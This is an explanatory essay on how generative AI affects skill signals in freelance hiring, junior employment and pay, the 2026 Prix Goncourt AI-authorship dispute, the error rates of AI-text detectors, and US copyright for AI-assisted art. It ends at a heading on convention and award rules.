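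AI can also make a signal of skill more informative. Imagine a skilled engineer whose poor English makes a convincing pitch almost as hard for her to write as for an unskilled rival, so neither finds it worth the effort. If AI corrects her English but can't supply the engineering, writing the pitch might become worthwhile for her but not for her rival. Employers could then use the pitch to tell them apart.

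In *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. They then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. When writers could use ChatGPT, the judges' errors were 4 to 9 percent larger, and the judges wanted more background checks and market research, which cost more than reading a pitch. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately because, among these writers, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches significantly more than non-experts'.

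In the model Cowgill and colleagues use to explain this, the outcome depends on whether AI helps experts or novices more, and by how much. Judges make more mistakes if it helps novices somewhat more, because the pitches become alike, and fewer if it helps experts much more. Judges would also do better if AI helped novices so much that their pitches surpassed the experts', because judges could then learn to distrust polish.

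### Cover letters lose their value

Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, let economists observe this outside an experiment. Employers post a task, and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal that works like a cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs and scored each proposal on how closely it fitted the job advertised. Before people widely used AI to write, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored gave a freelancer the same advantage as cutting her price by $26, a considerable sum when most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it took effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

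After AI writing tools spread, employers gave far less weight to tailoring, and a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able freelancers tended to need higher prices to take a job, so they lost work when employers had little except price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off, because they hired less able freelancers but paid them less.

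Those losses were calculated for a market where the signal has disappeared completely. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured what happened on the same platform in the five months after April 2023, when it introduced a button that wrote a proposal for the job a freelancer was viewing. Only freelancers on the more expensive plans had the button, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Freelancers who had written the least tailored proposals improved the most, as one would expect from the experiments on skill compression.

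The link between a well-tailored proposal and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent. It also weakened for freelancers who hadn't used the AI tool. A freelancer who spent an evening on her proposal benefited less from it because others could produce something similar with one click. Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones, possibly because they knew what proposals used to look like.

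Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the number of people hired, so the simulated losses look like an upper limit, at least for the first few months. Employers relied more on reputation scores, which the platform calculates from a freelancer's past work there. The link between these scores and employers' replies grew by 22 percent. The scores are hard to fake with AI and newcomers don't have them, so a tool that helped beginners write like veterans also gave employers more reason to choose veterans.

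### Clients who care less about skill

Experts would face a bigger threat if clients could still recognise skill but no longer wanted to pay for it. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for such a change on Upwork, using data on 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They sorted the information clients could see about each freelancer into four groups: self-description, education and job history, reputation on the site, and price. The first three are signals of human capital, the skills and knowledge a person brings to work.

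Siddiq and Zhang built a model for each three-month period to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. They measured the weight of each group of predictors by how much the prediction changed when they added that group to every possible combination of the others. They then compared work that AI can do much of, such as translation, with work it can do little of, such as audio production, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

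The combined weight of the human-capital signals fell by about 7.8 percent in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the weight of price rose by about 1.1 percent. Both changes were still growing in the last year of data, when they reached 10.1 and 1.8 percent. Freelancers with strong signals also lost part of their lead in contracts over those with weak ones. Work shifted towards cheaper freelancers in that last year, so clients probably weren't using a high price as a new sign of quality.

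Clients have reason to ignore a well-written profile now that ChatGPT makes one easier to write, but ChatGPT doesn't make a degree or ten years at a bank easier to get. Even so, the weight clients gave to education and job history fell by 2.4 percent, nearly as much as the 2.8 percent drop for self-description. This suggests that some clients had decided they could manage with less skill, and weren't just struggling to find it.

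But the 7.8 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The four weights must add up to the predicted number of contracts, and contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7 percent. As Siddiq and Zhang point out, the total weight therefore had to fall by about that much whatever clients thought of skill. It is more informative that all three kinds of signal lost weight while price went the other way. Siddiq and Zhang also had only one snapshot of profiles and prices, from March 2026, and it left out people who had closed their accounts. If the freelancers who left were the ones hit hardest, the true effect could be larger.

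The weight of reputation fell by 2.9 percent on Upwork but rose on Freelancer.com. The difference may come from the dates or the methods. In 2023 employers had just lost one source of information and wanted another. By 2026 more of them may have believed that almost anyone with AI could do the job. If so, reputation protected experienced freelancers in the kinds of work most exposed to AI only temporarily.

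Chin and colleagues found that between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. But projects that involved AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than others of the same type posted in the same month. These projects often combined tasks that clients had rarely asked one person to do before. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, and a larger budget may simply mean a larger job. Still, the pattern fits the expertise model, since a client who can get a blog post from ChatGPT may still pay well for someone who can run the whole campaign.

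### Fewer first jobs

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with other firms, although one might expect adopters to hire more beginners if AI helps beginners most. The May 2026 version of the paper uses the résumés of about 65 million American workers to follow employment at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. The relative decline in junior employment began in early 2023 and reached about 9 percent after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing as before.

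This doesn't contradict the experiments, in which novices and experts did the same task. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger points out that a firm can also decide not to give the task to any worker, which an experiment that gives workers a tool can't capture. Juniors and seniors also usually do different work. A first-year lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and plans strategy.

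Suppose a law firm has 100 hours of junior work a week. AI takes over 30 of those hours, and juniors who use AI finish the other 70 hours of work in 50. The firm now needs half as much junior time, even though each junior's memos are closer in quality to a partner's. It would need more than 50 hours if the partners passed down some of their own work, say 10 hours of it, or if cheaper memos attracted many new clients.

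Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, firms using AI listed fewer of the tasks AI does well in their advertisements for junior jobs. They found little evidence that senior tasks had moved into those jobs. So although AI could help juniors do harder work, firms don't seem to have been giving them that work.

Firms reduced junior employment mostly by hiring fewer juniors, and those who already had jobs became less likely to leave. Credentials made some difference to who lost out. Juniors from mid-ranked universities had the largest declines, while those from the most and least prestigious ones did better.

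The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have handed much junior work to it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms cut back because of what they expected AI to do soon. If firms expected too much, hiring could recover, though this looks less likely now that AI has improved so much since 2023. Firms that adopt AI early are larger than others and differ from them in other ways. The researchers found that industry trends and rising interest rates didn't explain the decline. Even so, a 9 percent fall at early adopters doesn't mean a 9 percent fall across the economy, since other firms may have hired some of the same people.

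*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found similar evidence in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The economists did not find widespread job losses, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent.

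Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Some of the differences between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic. The shortfall also shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, also links exposure to AI with fewer early-career hires across most sectors, but some of the shifts it finds also started during the pandemic.

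Fortune (2026) lists critics' other explanations for the shortfall, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and remote work. Interest rates are now a less convincing explanation, because the shortfall kept widening long after rates peaked. It also persists when technology firms are excluded, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

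Evidence from Norway suggests that the effect is not general. Roberto Iacono, an economist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and Dennis Facius of the European University Institute analysed records of all the country's employers and employees from 2015 to March 2025. They found "no solid evidence" that AI had displaced young workers in exposed occupations. Complete records are better than a sample of firms that use one payroll company, but these end before the American shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026. Both results could be right if Norwegian firms adopted AI later or responded to it differently.

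Economists also disagree about whether the adjustment comes through jobs or pay. The expertise model implies that when AI does a junior's expert tasks, more people should be able to do the job, for less money. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that pay fell by 4.9 percent in American occupations with high exposure relative to those with low exposure, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found fewer young workers and little change in base pay. Neither study found employment growth like that of inventory clerks. Perhaps AI is removing so much junior work that firms need fewer juniors even though more people could do the job. That would fit the other half of the model, in which jobs that lose tasks shrink.

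### What a year of school or practice is worth

Employers can also change how much they pay for a degree or experience. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) found that the pay advantage of American college graduates fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, after four decades of growth. On the logarithmic scale economists normally use for this measure, graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more. Pay growth slowed most in occupations highly exposed to AI, which employ many graduates.

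Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, separate schooling from experience. They used American earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of school was associated with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the exposed occupations. That return then fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the less exposed occupations. That drop would lower the pay gain associated with four more years of school from about 35 percent to about 32 percent.

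They argue that school mostly teaches codified knowledge, which people can write down and AI can now supply. Work teaches tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully explain, such as a caseworker's sense of which clients need a second call. If the two kinds of knowledge are more useful together, tacit knowledge becomes more valuable when AI makes codified knowledge easier to get. The Dallas Fed, one of America's regional central banks, made a similar argument in February 2026. Codified knowledge is the expert part of a new graduate's job but the routine part of an experienced colleague's, so AI can replace the graduate while helping the colleague.

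The results on experience partly agree. For someone three years out of school, the gain in pay from another year of experience rose by 0.26 percentage points. At fifteen years it hadn't changed, and at twenty-five it had fallen by 0.12 points. This drop means that an extra year late in a career adds less to pay than it used to, not that veterans now earn less than beginners. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think people learn tacit knowledge fastest early on, while some of what veterans know belongs to ways of working that AI has made obsolete.

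Almost everyone in these earnings data finished school before ChatGPT existed, so employers can't have marked down their degrees over AI use. The fall in the return to schooling therefore looks like a fall in what employers pay for the skills people learned. Doubts about whether recent graduates learned anything would add to that fall, but few of those graduates are in the data yet.

The figures also have limits. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measure experience by years since leaving school, so a decade spent raising children counts the same as a decade in an office. And earnings data include only people with jobs, so the return to experience leaves out a 23-year-old who can't get hired.

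Employers in occupations exposed to AI pay more for workers with a few years of experience, but they seem to be offering fewer jobs where beginners can get it. Autor and Thompson note that firms can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else. They expect apprenticeships, residencies, clerkships and simulators to fill the gap, as these already do in medicine and aviation. Some of these programs are unpaid and others charge the trainee, so beginners who used to earn a wage while they learned might have to find the money before they start.

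## Where do writers and publishers draw the line on AI?

Nobody needs a licence or degree to write novels, so it is up to publishers and prize juries to keep AI out. Most of those that have taken a position let writers ask a chatbot for facts, and sometimes for ideas, but require them to write the sentences themselves. Because publishers and juries see only the finished text, they rely on what writers admit and on software that guesses where the text came from.

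### Two novels and one prize

The Prix Goncourt is France's leading literary award. It pays about ten euros but can add hundreds of thousands of copies to a book's sales, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026). On 2 September 2026 the Académie Goncourt, the writers who award the prize, announced a longlist of 16 novels. One was *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), the first novel by Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born author who lives in Quebec.

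In mid-September an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Expose your Claude", after Anthropic's chatbot) accused Orélien of using AI to write the book. It posted results from the AI detector Pangram, which had rated all twenty extracts "100% AI", according to Lui Magazine's *Prix Goncourt 2026 sélection* (2026). Samuel Fitoussi, an essayist and columnist for *Le Figaro*, later acknowledged belonging to the group behind the account. Orélien denied the accusation and said he was putting together a file with his publishers to prove that he had written the book. He linked the attacks to racism he had faced since arriving in France.

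The academy's president, the novelist Philippe Claudel, at first urged caution and said he always gave the benefit of the doubt, according to Franceinfo's *L’écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA*. On 24 September the academy still had the novel on its list and was asking Orélien to explain. Meanwhile Canadian journalists reported that texts he had published more than ten years earlier contained copied passages. One of those texts had won an award, and some of its sentences nearly matched ones in a book from 1960, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), a digest of press coverage. On 25 September the academy dropped the novel.

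The academy cited both the plagiarism and the AI allegations as reasons for its decision. It said that analyses by researchers and journalists agreed that the novel was "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence". It said its role was to honour literature written by men and women, and that it did not endorse "in any way the creation of texts generated with the help of AI". One member, Pascal Bruckner, said publicly that he had opposed the decision. In October Claudel defended the decision, saying that everything had pointed the same way, whichever detector one used.

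On 6 October the academy cut the list to eight novels, and all eight were run through Pangram, as RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reported. One was *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, in which Philippe Jaenada, who has written several books about real crimes, reinvestigates the unsolved killing of a young Breton woman in Paris in 1949. It won the prize on 3 November in the first round, by six votes to three. The next morning Jaenada said on France Inter radio that he had used ChatGPT three times for the book.

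He gave the details over the next few days, as Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) reports. He asked two chatbots whether a young woman's long hair or a Paris pavement would dry faster on a 17-degree night with little wind, and got absurdly precise answers that contradicted each other. He also used AI to find out whether a corpse's fingers wrinkle in hot water, as living people's do. And he hid half a sentence by ChatGPT in the text as a game for readers. Dozens of them sent him guesses, all wrong. The half-sentence is ten words long and appears on page 215, in a joke that believing costs nothing but doesn't put food on the table either.

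By the two writers' own accounts, the academy dropped the one who used AI less. Orélien admits to using it only for historical research, while Jaenada admits to using it for research and ten words of prose. The academy based its decision instead on the plagiarism and on detectors, which suggested that AI had produced most of Orélien's novel.

So the academy distinguished by quantity, between a book that is largely AI's work and one that contains a little of it. It did not say how much is too much, and its September statement, read literally, rules out even ten words. It is also unclear whether the jurors meant to accept Jaenada's ten. On the day of the vote he told them which words they were, but Schwartz (2026), in *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt*, notes that he did not say whether this was before or after they voted. The academy is preparing to clarify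 its rules.

People on social media accused the academy of a double standard, but the jury had different grounds for excluding the newcomer than for any objection to the established author it crowned. The jurors believed the newcomer had used AI for most of his novel and knew of only ten AI-written words in the other man's, and only one of them was accused of plagiarism. Stronger evidence that gatekeepers protect insiders would be an established author whose novel also scored 100 percent and stayed on the list.

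### A short story and a horror novel

Other institutions have responded differently to similar evidence. In 2026 readers noticed that "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, one of the five winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, also scored 100 percent on the AI detector Pangram. The literary magazine *Granta*, a partner in the prize, had published the story. According to the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), *Granta* and the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, stood by the story, arguing that detectors make mistakes. The foundation said it was reviewing how it selects winners.

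In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after readers said that parts of it looked AI-generated. Ballard denied writing it with AI and told *The New York Times* that someone she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had used it. If that is true, she broke the rule against AI text without knowing it. Editors, copy-editors and translators often work on novels too, so an author who promises that a book contains no AI text is also making that promise for them.

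The Authors Guild, the largest organisation of professional writers in the United States, says publishers should never cancel a contract or pull a book based only on accusations or detector results, and that doing so would be a serious breach of contract. It wants publishers to disclose how they check manuscripts and give authors a full chance to defend themselves. Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, was more cautious than the academy. It suspended promotion of his novel, saying this was for his wellbeing and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegations. His French publisher, Grasset, publicly backed him.

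### Rules and certificates

Since 2025, the Authors Guild has also offered a "Human Authored" certificate, which lets authors register a book and print a logo on it. A person must have written all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors may still use AI to check spelling and grammar, and for research and brainstorming, which don't change the text. Jaenada's novel would probably qualify. American copyright law similarly protects only what a person wrote, so publishers also have a commercial reason to care who wrote the sentences.

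The Guild takes the author's word for all this. An author declares that the book meets the conditions and signs a licence to use the logo, and the Guild doesn't examine drafts or watch anyone write. An author who lies risks exposure and a legal claim over misuse of the logo, but can get the certificate as easily as an honest one. The certificate is therefore a weak signal in Spence's sense. It can still help honest authors state their position, and it gives the Guild grounds to act if a lie comes out.

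Some organisations have stricter rules. In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, announced that nominees could use some AI if they disclosed it, and that voters would decide how to judge it. After members objected, the association replaced the rule within days. A work is now ineligible if its author used a large language model at any point in writing it. Nominees must still disclose such use, and those who do are disqualified. Under this rule, Jaenada's ten words would have made his book ineligible, and his question about the corpse's fingers might have done so too, depending on whether research counts as writing.

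French publishers have no common rules. According to Yaktu, Éditions de l'Observatoire has announced a "100% human" label, and others are considering contract clauses about working methods or asking authors to keep drafts and file histories. Drafts are better evidence than a declaration because they record how a book developed, but requiring them burdens writers who work on paper or throw drafts away. They are also becoming easier to fake, since software that can write a chapter can also write rough drafts of it. Another possibility is a separate competition for AI-assisted work. *Après le scandale Goncourt, ce prix veut récompenser le meilleur roman IA* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that a contest reserved for works written jointly with AI opened for entries in October.

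### What a detector measures

An AI detector is a program trained on examples of human and AI writing to estimate how closely a new text resembles each. Some detectors, including GPTZero, rely on perplexity, which is how unpredictable the word choices are for a language model, and burstiness, which is how much that unpredictability varies through the text. AI prose tends to be predictable throughout, while people are more likely to follow a plain sentence with a strange one. Pangram does not use perplexity. Its makers trained it partly by finding human texts it had wrongly flagged and training it on more texts like them.

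AI detectors judge only the text, so they would have to give the same page the same score whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A novelist who takes her plot, characters and chapter outline from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself will probably pass. One who writes a whole novel unaided and then asks a chatbot to smooth the prose may fail, although many readers would consider her the more genuine author.

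People also misread the scores. On some detectors, "100% AI" means that the software attributed all of the text to AI, not that the result is certain. The Authors Guild found it unclear what many of the percentages measure. Max Spero, who co-founded Pangram and has a commercial interest in its software, said there was no doubt that AI was present in Orélien's novel, but also that the analysis is statistical and some uncertainty remains.

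### How often detectors are wrong

AI detectors can miss AI text, or they can flag human writing as AI's, which is called a false positive. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector on nearly 2,000 human passages, ranging from restaurant reviews to extracts from novels, and on AI versions of them. The three commercial products did much better than the open-source one. Pangram's rates of both errors were near zero, even on passages of under 50 words and on text that had gone through "humanizers", programs designed to disguise AI writing.

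Epoch AI, a research group, ran a harder test on the same three commercial detectors in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent AI models together wrote 297 passages from short, plain requests and another 297 in which they imitated a real author's style after reading five of that author's passages.

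| | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | Plain AI text missed (of 297) | Style imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Any of these detectors will catch someone who asks for a story and pastes in the result. Text that imitated a particular author got past them between 10 and 18 percent of the time. The misses were mostly in scientific writing, where Pangram failed to flag a quarter of the imitations. In fiction it missed only one in 99, so a prize jury is more likely to catch an imitation than a scientific journal is. But Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages, or about 10 percent, so a jury that relied on it would accuse many honest novelists.

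Even if the true error rate were 0.6 percent, a sample of 495 would produce no errors about one time in twenty. The sample also came from only 99 people, and Epoch did not test AI text that someone had edited by hand, which is probably the most common way to disguise it. Both the detectors and the models have changed since June.

In a smaller test, the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all published in 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram rated all ten as 0 percent AI. Originality.ai never went above 1 percent, and Grammarly never above 9. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 percent, with 66 percent for an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71 percent AI. The test can show that a detector mislabels human writing, but with only ten articles and no AI text, it can't show that a detector is reliable, since a program that called everything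 human would have had a perfect score.

The Guild argues that detectors will tend to flag polished writing because language models learned from polished prose. Its own results support this only for the worse detectors, because the better ones had no trouble with edited professional articles. The choice of detector therefore matters more than the Guild's warning suggests, and readers who paste a page into the first free tool they find may be using one of the bad ones.

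### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence that AI detectors are unfair is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American schoolchildren. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and very few of the American ones. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, so programs that look for predictable text can wrongly flag their work. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share wrongly flagged fell to about 12 percent.

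That 61 percent describes the software of 2023, and people should not quote it as the error rate of Pangram or GPTZero today. A detector that ignores perplexity avoids the mistake the researchers found, but a smaller bias could remain. Epoch chose well-known writers, and the Guild tested its own staff's professional prose, so neither test is much evidence of how detectors perform on a student or a first-time author working in a third language. Anyone using a detector on their work should first ask for its error rate on similar writers.

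Anything in Orélien's style that misleads the software will probably mislead it each time, so twenty extracts of his writing are not twenty separate tests. Lui Magazine makes this objection in literary terms, arguing that a very rhythmic, image-filled sentence shaped by spoken Creole can resemble many things. Claudel points out that all the detectors agreed, but programs trained on similar examples can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

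Even so, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, twenty wrong flags in a row would be practically impossible by chance, so either AI wrote at least some of those passages or the detector consistently flags this author's writing by mistake. Epoch found that Pangram never wrongly flagged any of its 99 writers. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said she had suspected AI before she used a detector because of repeated turns of phrase, a habit of grouping things in threes and a very even style. But a correct flag would not show whether a chatbot invented the story, translated it or polished a finished draft, and the academy's phrase "largely the product" does not distinguish between these uses.

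### Why a flag can mean little when cheating is rare

A low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations, because the number also depends on how many submissions are human-written. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions and checks them with a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human work and catches 80 percent of AI work. If 100 submissions are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human ones. An editor who rejects all 89 will be right about nine times in ten.

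Now suppose only 20 submissions are AI-written. The detector rightly flags 16 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 human ones. The software is exactly as accurate as before, but nearly four in ten of the people it flags are innocent. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (AI entries × catch rate) ÷ (AI entries × catch rate + human entries × false positive rate)

The formula also shows that the share of correct flags depends heavily on the false positive rate. If 20 of 1,000 entries are AI-written and a detector catches 16 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means that about one human writer is wrongly flagged and 94 percent of the flags are right. At 10 percent, Originality.ai's rate on Epoch's fiction, 98 human writers are wrongly flagged and only 14 percent of the flags are right.

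Editors don't know what share of their submissions is AI-written, though they need that figure most. A magazine that pays for stories and accepts entries from anyone online will probably get many AI-written ones. A longlist of sixteen novels from established publishers should contain a smaller share, so a flag on one of those novels needs more support from other evidence. Someone who tests every new novel and publicises only the ones that fail is like an editor screening 1,000 submissions, except that the public can't see how many other books the accuser tested.

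A detector's flag is more likely to be correct when a reader already has other reasons to suspect AI. If a careful reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI wrote a story, a flag from the detector in the example raises that chance to nearly 99 percent. This holds only if she formed her suspicion before seeing the score and didn't rely on the same features as the software. A reader who notices the uniform style after hearing that the book scored 100 percent has added almost no evidence.

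### What the line protects, and whom it punishes

Writers have reasonable grounds for wanting the line. Few customers care who typed a support answer if it solves their problem, but many people read a novel partly because somebody lived, noticed or imagined what is in it, so how the book was made matters to them. The Académie Goncourt wanted to send a message to the school pupils and prisoners who take part in its sister prizes, whose writing may be worse than a chatbot's for years before it gets better. Fitoussi said he was defending writing against the disappearance of reading and human creation.

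Publishers also have practical reasons to restrict AI. The Guild says scammers have flooded online bookshops with AI-generated books and contests report an abundance of AI entries. A small jury can't read ten times as many stories, so a ban protects human entrants' chance of being read. Editors also can't rely on fluent prose as a sign of care when AI can produce it. *The New York Times* found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a non-fiction book about AI's effect on truth. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and called them accidental.

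These arguments support stopping people from generating whole works with AI, but they are much weaker against using it for ten words or a research question. A flood of machine-made entries harms other writers, but Jaenada's joke on page 215 didn't keep anyone else off the longlist.

Most objections to the line concern how people enforce it. Some writers told the Guild that they have changed their style to avoid sounding like AI, so a rule meant to protect human writing is changing how humans write. The pressure is heaviest on those with plain or very regular prose, and on beginners, who have no books from before 2022 to show that they have always written that way. Orélien, a first-time novelist, had to offer a file of evidence instead, and the academy acted within about two weeks of the first accusation. Journalists accused him of plagiarising the older texts that might have helped him.

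The line also penalises writers who are open about using AI. Jaenada's half-sentence got past dozens of readers who were looking for it, so the public knows about it only because he told them. He then had to issue a statement denying that he had used AI to write his book, and reveal the sentence on the radio to end the argument. A novelist who had done the same and kept quiet would have avoided the dispute. The Nebula rule goes further, because it disqualifies a nominee who admits to using a chatbot once but doesn't exclude one who lies about it unless somebody can prove the lie.

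Juries could make it easier for writers to be honest by stating in advance which uses of AI they accept, and by asking about them before the longlist instead of after the prize. That would fit the Guild's distinction between trivial and substantial amounts of AI-generated text, though someone would still have to decide what counts as trivial. It would do little about writers who use AI for whole chapters and deny it. In those cases, a jury can treat a detector's result as a reason to ask for drafts and talk to the author about the book. The academy had begun to do this when it asked Orélien for an explanation on 24 September, but it removed his novel the next day.

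## Where do visual artists draw the line on AI?

Painters had a similar argument about the camera. Reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, the French poet and critic Charles Baudelaire called photography the refuge of any would-be painter "too ill-endowed or too lazy to complete his studies". He accepted it as a way to keep records for science and art, but he did not think it could be art. Illustrators now say much the same about AI, that it lets people with little training produce pictures that used to take years of practice.

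Photography won acceptance gradually. In 1862 French courts ruled that photographs could have the same legal protection as paintings, although Ingres and other painters signed a protest. In 1884 the US Supreme Court did the same for a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde. Photographers set up their own exhibitions and magazines, and the Museum of Modern Art in New York opened a photography department in 1940. They won largely by pointing to the choices they still made, such as pose, light and timing. Their success did not help painters of miniature portraits, who had already lost most of their customers to cheap photographs.

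The comparison with a camera fails in one important respect. An image generator learns from a huge collection of existing pictures, many by artists whom nobody asked for permission, and its output depends on them. Someone who photographs a hillside relies on the hillside, the lens and her own choices. A photographer also has more direct control over the result, and American copyright law treats the two differently for that reason.

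### Who is the author?

In the United States, copyright begins when someone creates a work, but American creators generally have to register it with the Copyright Office before they can sue anyone for copying it. If a picture has no copyright, anyone may print and sell it.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with the simplest case. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his software, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The judges held that the law requires a human author, noting that a copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that an author's spouse or children can inherit some of the rights. They did not consider his argument that he was the author because he had built and used the software, since he had raised it too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2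 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

Jason Allen's case is harder because he says he is the author. He made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney, and it won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), he says he spent more than 100 hours on it. He entered at least 624 prompts (written instructions to the software), then retouched his favourite result in Photoshop and enlarged it.

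The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had made. He declined, the Office refused to register the picture, and he sued in 2024. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the case was still pending in July 2026. So far the Office has ruled that prompts alone don't make someone an author, but no court has.

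The Office set out this view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, published in January 2025. Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The Office concluded that a prompt conveys only an idea, because the software available at the time decided how to express it. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the Office's examples, a picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand that appeared in the picture.

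The government gave more examples in its January 2026 brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Someone asked Midjourney for a happy white bunny with low ears and got four different bunnies, several with their ears up and one with an ear missing. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers. The brief compares a person writing prompts to a collector who commissions a painting and turns down several attempts before accepting one. The collector isn't the painter, however hard he worked to explain what he wanted. American copyright law doesn't reward effort in itself, and the government argues that Allen's need for 624 attempts shows how little control each one gave him.

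Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. He argues that photographers get copyright in lucky shots, so chance can't disqualify him. He also cites a law review article that says Napoleon Sarony, who took the Wilde portrait, had assistants stage the scene and operate the camera. The government replies that the Supreme Court didn't consider any assistants and credited Sarony with the pose, costume and light.

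The camera comparison works well for selecting images but less well for making them. A photographer who keeps one frame out of 600 decided where to stand for each one, while Midjourney determined most of what was in the pictures Allen chose from. But this is a difference of degree, and software is reducing it. The brief says the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which let people change a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move the lamp and turn the sitter's head makes some of the choices that made Sarony an author.

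Another lawsuit involves a different mix of human and AI work, with a person's composition and software's brushwork. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that Ankit Sahni sued in May 2026 after the Copyright Office refused to register an image he made by having AI software redo his own sunset photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

Copyright therefore does little to keep out AI art. The Copyright Office doesn't judge artistic merit, and by April 2026 it had registered more than 6,000 works that include AI-generated material (Schliep, 2026, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*). It denies protection only to the AI-generated parts of a picture, and it can't stop anyone from exhibiting or selling the whole picture.

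### Rules at conventions and awards

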